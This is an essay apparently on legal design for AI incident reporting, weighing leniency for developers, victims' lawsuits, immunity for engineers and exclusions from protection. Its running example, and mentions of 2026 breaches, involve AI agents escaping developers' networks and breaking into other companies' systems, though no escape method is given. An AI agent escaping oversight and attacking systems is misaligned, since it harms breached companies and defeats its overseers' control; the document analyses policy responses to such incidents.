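Employees who admit their own mistakes have a stronger claim to protection than their employers. A regulator can often persuade a company to report by offering a smaller fine, but the offer fails if the company fears lawsuits more than it fears the regulator. Lawmakers could keep the report out of those lawsuits, but that would hurt victims who need evidence. Protecting employees would hurt victims much less, since victims would normally sue the company.

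### When a smaller fine is enough

The basic economic argument for leniency comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average cost of each choice, will report a violation if the penalty for reporting is no more than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught after staying silent.

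Suppose a regulator has a 0.2 chance of discovering an escape that a developer keeps quiet, and would then fine the developer $1 million. Silence costs the developer $200,000 on average. If the fine for a reported escape is $200,000 or less, the developer does at least as well by reporting.

If a developer that reports an escape is fined exactly $200,000, it expects to pay the same amount as if it had stayed silent, so it has as much reason as before to prevent escapes. According to Kaplow and Shavell, the regulator saves the cost of detecting companies that come forward, and those companies benefit from facing a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Full immunity would also encourage developers to report, but a developer that expects to pay nothing has less reason to check its network settings.

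A discount for reporting works only if companies are penalized for not reporting, and few AI laws outside the largest powers do that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions on serious incidents that state both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it, and two of those originate in EU law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own.

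### When the company fears someone else more

An AI developer may also face claims from the company its agent attacked, from customers and from state attorneys general. These claimants don't have to honour the regulator's discount, and they may learn something from the report.

Suppose these other claims would cost the developer $50 million if they succeeded. If it stays silent, the chance of that is 0.1, because the victim might trace the attack without help. If it reports, the chance rises to 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice changes:

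- Silence costs 0.2 × $1 million plus 0.1 × $50 million, or $5.2 million.
- Reporting costs 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million, even if the regulator waives its whole fine.

The developer saves $9.8 million on average by not reporting. The regulator has already waived everything it can, so it would have to pay the developer that amount to make reporting worthwhile.

In symbols, the company reports if *r* + *q₁L* ≤ *pF* + *q₀L*. Here *r* is the penalty for reporting, *F* is the fine for silence, and *p* is the chance that the regulator detects it. *L* is the other liability, *q₀* is the chance of incurring it after silence, and *q₁* is the chance of incurring it after a report. Kaplow and Shavell's rule is the special case in which a report does not change the chance of other liability.

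The regulator could instead raise the fine for silence, but the fine would have to reach $50 million before reporting and staying silent cost the same. The table shows this and some other changes, always assuming that the regulator fines only companies that stay silent.

| What changes | Average cost of silence | Average cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.2 million | $15 million |
| The regulator is certain to find out | $6 million | $15 million |
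| The fine rises to $50 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| The victim has already traced the attack, so the chance of liability is 0.3 either way | $15.2 million | $15 million |
| The law stops the report from helping claimants, so the chance stays at 0.1 | $5.2 million | $5 million |

The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking its reporting duties, so a company that failed to report for 25 days could face a $50 million fine. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation.

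The result depends heavily on how much a report helps claimants. With these figures, the developer would report only if doing so raised the chance of liability from 0.1 to no more than 0.104. Nobody appears to have measured this increase for AI incidents. The model also leaves out other reasons to report, such as keeping customers' trust or protecting executives from an obstruction charge like the one against Uber's security chief.

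### Victims' claims

If the law keeps reports out of lawsuits, some victims will recover less. Suppose the whole $50 million would go to the company whose records the agent copied. If the developer reports, that company recovers an average of $15 million when it can use the report and $5 million when the law bars that use.

The bar costs the victim nothing if the developer would otherwise have stayed silent, because the victim's chance of success is 0.1 either way. If the developer would have reported anyway, the victim loses $10 million on average. Since the bar never increases what a victim recovers, victims as a group can gain only if the extra reports prevent later incidents, and there is little evidence of that even in aviation and on the railways.

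Supporters of protection reply that victims could still get the facts from the server logs and the engineer's testimony, and that a separate rule could require the developer to tell them about the intrusion. But a developer that must identify itself to its victims loses much of the benefit of keeping the report out of court.

Lawmakers could also make the report matter less by letting victims recover damages without proving carelessness. The Montreal Convention already requires airlines to compensate passengers injured in accidents on international flights, up to roughly $200,000 each, whether or not the airline was at fault. A family can recover that sum without seeing any pilot's safety report. A similar rule for AI would work when the victim knows whose agent broke in. But if the agent left no trace, the developer would have even more reason to stay silent.

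A bar on lawsuits would also have to cover every law that victims might use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right to sue, but that they can sue under other EU law when someone violates their rights. A bar limited to the AI Act would therefore do little to reassure a developer.

### Reports as cover for recklessness

A developer could run a test it knew to be dangerous, report the result and claim protection. The usual answer is to exclude reckless companies. A developer could also put its most damaging documents into the report to keep them out of court. To prevent this, protection is usually limited to material that the company created for the report, as in several American laws.

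A vague exclusion can defeat the purpose of the protection. Suppose the law keeps the report from helping claimants, so that reporting costs $5 million and staying silent costs $5.2 million. If a court later decides that the developer was reckless, the developer loses the protection and pays the $1 million fine, raising its average cost of reporting to $16 million. A developer whose lawyers see even a 2% chance of that ruling can expect to pay less by staying silent.

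Protection and penalties for concealment work better together than either does alone, because a penalty gives developers a reason to report even when protection is less certain. If the developer also risked $10 million for hiding the incident, silence would have an expected cost of $7.2 million, and it would report as long as the chance of losing protection was no more than 20%.

Lawmakers can also tie exclusions to facts that a company can check before it reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy does this in part. It generally waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm, and the agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The agency can also recommend prosecuting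 individual managers and employees, so an engineer could remain under investigation even after the agency waived the punitive part of her employer's fine.

### Public distrust and control of the evidence

After the summer of 2026, many people would see protection as a reward for companies that lost control of their agents. In a comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers could offer AI companies immunity. He also claimed that Anthropic had not been examining its own logs until OpenAI disclosed its breach, and that "the public knew nothing until the providers chose to say". A law that had kept OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents out of California's lawsuit would have been hard to defend to voters that November.

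Flores slightly overstates the companies' control. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists other ways the public learned of recent incidents, including independent research, government evaluators and companies that the agents had breached.

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot whose article Flores was answering, makes a proposal that partly addresses the distrust. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This would let other developers learn, but people who want the company punished would still need a law that leaves regulators free to bring a case on other evidence.

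Regulators may have little evidence besides developers' incident reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems.

Governments can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report basic facts and protecting only the explanation. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports as a reliable benchmark because collisions could be compared with miles driven. It compared them with a public database that relies on media coverage, where incidents appeared an average of 170 days late. Governments could likewise require AI developers to report every escape and the number of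 tests they ran, without protecting those facts from use in enforcement.

But an escape may have no witnesses, whereas a collision on a public road usually does. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, finding more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation. An independent investigator with access to the logs would give the government evidence that did not depend on the company's candour.

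### Protection for staff alone

Some reformers would protect people but not companies. The governor of California commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to advise the state before it passed SB 53. The report's eight principles include whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators, but no safe harbour for developers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also expect incident reports to help regulators update their enforcement powers.

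Protecting staff alone avoids most of the objections to corporate protection. The company whose records the agent copied could still sue the developer, which has far more money than the engineer.

Kaplow and Shavell's rule applies to her as well, but her main penalty is dismissal, which an employer can't reduce by a fifth. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that her manager will discover the skipped check without her help. She has reason to admit it only if the penalty for admitting it is no worse for her than a 0.3 chance of losing her job and her visa. A warning or a day's retraining might be light enough. A regulator can't offer her a lighter penalty unless the law also binds her employer.

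The employer's control over much of what she writes weakens this approach. A company that expects her account to appear in a lawsuit may tell staff to write nothing and let its lawyers conduct the interviews. But barring all use of staff reports would let the company shield itself by sending every damaging fact through an employee.

Lawmakers could avoid both problems by protecting the author instead of the document. The engineer's account would be admissible against her employer but not against her. Her employer would still have an incentive to suppress the account, so the law would need to counter it, for example with a heavy penalty for failing to report the incident.

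### Reform proposals

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made one of the first detailed proposals for protecting companies. They wrote that developers might not report for fear of losing trade secrets, damaging their reputations, increasing their legal liability, or taking these risks while competitors did not. They also warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might lead some developers to test less rigorously.

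For a voluntary scheme, they suggested that developers pay a bond in advance and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. If a developer lost its bond when the regulator caught it hiding an incident, the bond in the example above would have to be $49 million to make up the $9.8 million difference. For a scheme set up by law, they proposed safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, with sanctions for misreporting.

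Their safe harbour would cover legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a narrow reading, a company would not incur liability by filing a report, much as under the EU's cybersecurity laws, but it would still face the $15 million in expected claims. A broader reading would block those claims and leave victims without that money. Three of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation or did the work there, so the proposal came partly from people whose employer could benefit.

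GovAI's brief, written after the breaches, would require more of developers. Safe harbours are one of its seven recommendations, and it recommends only piloting them. Others would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These rules would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, which Californian officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Regulators would also check that developers had fixed their failures.

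A pilot could show whether people report incidents more frankly when a regulator is lenient. It could not show what would happen if victims were also barred from using those reports in private lawsuits, unless legislators made that part of the pilot.

Michael Chatzipanagiotis compared the AI Act with aviation law in a 2026 journal article. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), he proposes separating reporting from liability and using independent investigators. In aviation, one body looks for the cause of a crash while courts and prosecutors decide who should pay or go to prison. American law bars the parties to a damages suit from using the official accident report, but they can still question witnesses and have experts examine the wreckage.

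Under separation, unlike a safe harbour, the company stays fully liable. In the example, separation would try to keep the chance of liability at 0.1 after a report without cancelling anyone's claim. It would work less well for an AI escape than for a plane crash, because the evidence would be logs on the developer's own computers rather than physical wreckage.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* also cites the EU's aviation regulation as proof that the law can require reports without punishing the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. But the aviation regulation mainly protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics, while Article 73 places the duty to report on companies. Protecting whoever has that duty would therefore help the company but not its engineers.

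Other proposals leave little room for protection. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts the development of the most advanced AI in the same "security-critical" category as civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous research in the life sciences. It would make reports compulsory so that the government could counter threats to national security. Officials who collect reports for that purpose would resist a rule against acting on them. The scheme covers incidents that happen after a company has deployed a system, so it would probably miss the engineer's test.

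### The engineer's report under four kinds of protection

Suppose the engineer reports what happened to a federal AI safety office a week after the break-in. Logs show that someone used her login to enter the wrong network setting, but they don't record the skipped check. The victim has complained to the FBI, and the engineer's visa needs renewing in six months.

If the office promises only secrecy, journalists and competitors cannot read the account, but the office can still share it with the FBI. If it did, an agent would know about the check before interviewing her. A hacking charge would probably still fail, but she could commit a crime by lying to the agent about the check. Immigration officials could also request the account.

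A memorandum of understanding in which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security agree not to ask for reports would improve her position for a while. The FBI agent would have to work from the logs and his own interviews, and might never hear about the check. But the State Department, which issues visas abroad, has not signed. Homeland Security could also withdraw before her renewal and ask for a report she filed while the agreement was in force. She probably could not sue to stop it.

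Congress could pass a limited-use rule barring federal and state authorities from using an incident report against anyone it identified, in criminal, civil or immigration cases. Prosecutors could not show the report to a jury, and a visa officer could not cite it. If the rule covered only the document, though, an FBI agent who had read it could ask a colleague who sat beside an employee identified in the report on the evening of the incident whether the employee had run the check. Prosecutors could then call the colleague as a witness. A visa officer could ask the employee herself whether she had ever broken her employer's security rules.

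Derivative-use immunity would block that route in a criminal case. Prosecutors would have to prove they found the colleague without the report, perhaps because they had already arranged to interview everyone on the team. They would also want to seal and date their evidence before anyone read her account, as the prosecutors in Oliver North's case did before he testified to Congress. Lawmakers would have to extend the immunity to visa decisions, which it does not normally cover.

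Prosecutors can reasonably object to giving this immunity automatically, because a manager who had knowingly ordered a dangerous test could file a long confession, then argue that prosecutors had found every later witness against him through it. An exception like the one in the 2005 patient safety act, which lets a judge release a protected report, would suit them better.

None of these four protections would save her job, or the visa that depends on it, because her manager already has the account she wrote the morning after the break-in. A rule that binds her employer matters more to her than the difference between limited use and derivative-use immunity.

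Lawmakers could extend the protection to that first account if she sent the office a copy within a set period, such as the ten days the FAA allows pilots. Her employer could use the account to repair its network settings and retrain her, but not to dismiss her. The victim could still use it to sue the company.

### Which conduct should lose protection?

The proposals differ in whom they would exclude, and some rules that seem similar would treat the engineer differently.

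| Proposal or rule | Whom it protects | What it excludes or penalises | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Companies | Negligent or deliberate misreporting | Not protected |
| GovAI | Apparently developers | No exclusions in the brief's summary | Probably not protected |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Companies | Certain serious or bad-faith cases | Not protected |
| European just-culture definition | Front-line staff and others | Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts | Unclear |
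| EU aviation regulation | People who report and people named in reports | Wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk with a profound failure of responsibility | Probably protected |
| FAA penalty waiver | Pilots | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and repeat violations | No waiver, because she skipped the check deliberately |

Kolt and colleagues would punish companies for false reports, but their proposal does not exclude dangerous conduct from protection if it is reported truthfully. A developer that knowingly ran a reckless test might therefore keep its safe harbour by describing the test accurately. Chatzipanagiotis recommends separating reporting from liability, which needs no list of exclusions because another body decides who was at fault.

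For staff, the difficulty is how to interpret "wilful". The *Just Culture Manifesto* from SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, protects people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but not for wilful violations. The engineer knew the rule and chose to break it, so a strict reader would exclude her from protection, while a lenient reader would ask what she intended to happen.

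The psychologist James Reason popularised a test in which managers ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If an employee skipped a check when she was late, and others on her team did the same, punishing her would not make the next test safer. The company should instead change the schedule or automate the check.

A law for AI staff could therefore exclude people based on what they intended or knew about the harm, so that breaking a rule on purpose would not be enough by itself. It would exclude anyone who meant an agent to escape, knew that it probably would, lied in the report or destroyed records. The engineer would keep her protection, but a manager who ignored repeated warnings might lose his.

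For companies, the more predictable exclusions would be for reporting late, deleting logs, failing to warn victims and failing to fix a weakness that an earlier report had identified. A company that avoided all of these failures could receive a smaller fine, but its victims would keep their claims against it.

Someone also has to decide whether a person has lost protection. In Britain, people can challenge the Civil Aviation Authority's decisions through an independent review panel, according to its guide *Just Culture*. An AI scheme would need a similar panel to rule before the safety office gave a report to investigators, because they could not forget what they had read if the panel later ruled in the engineer's favour.
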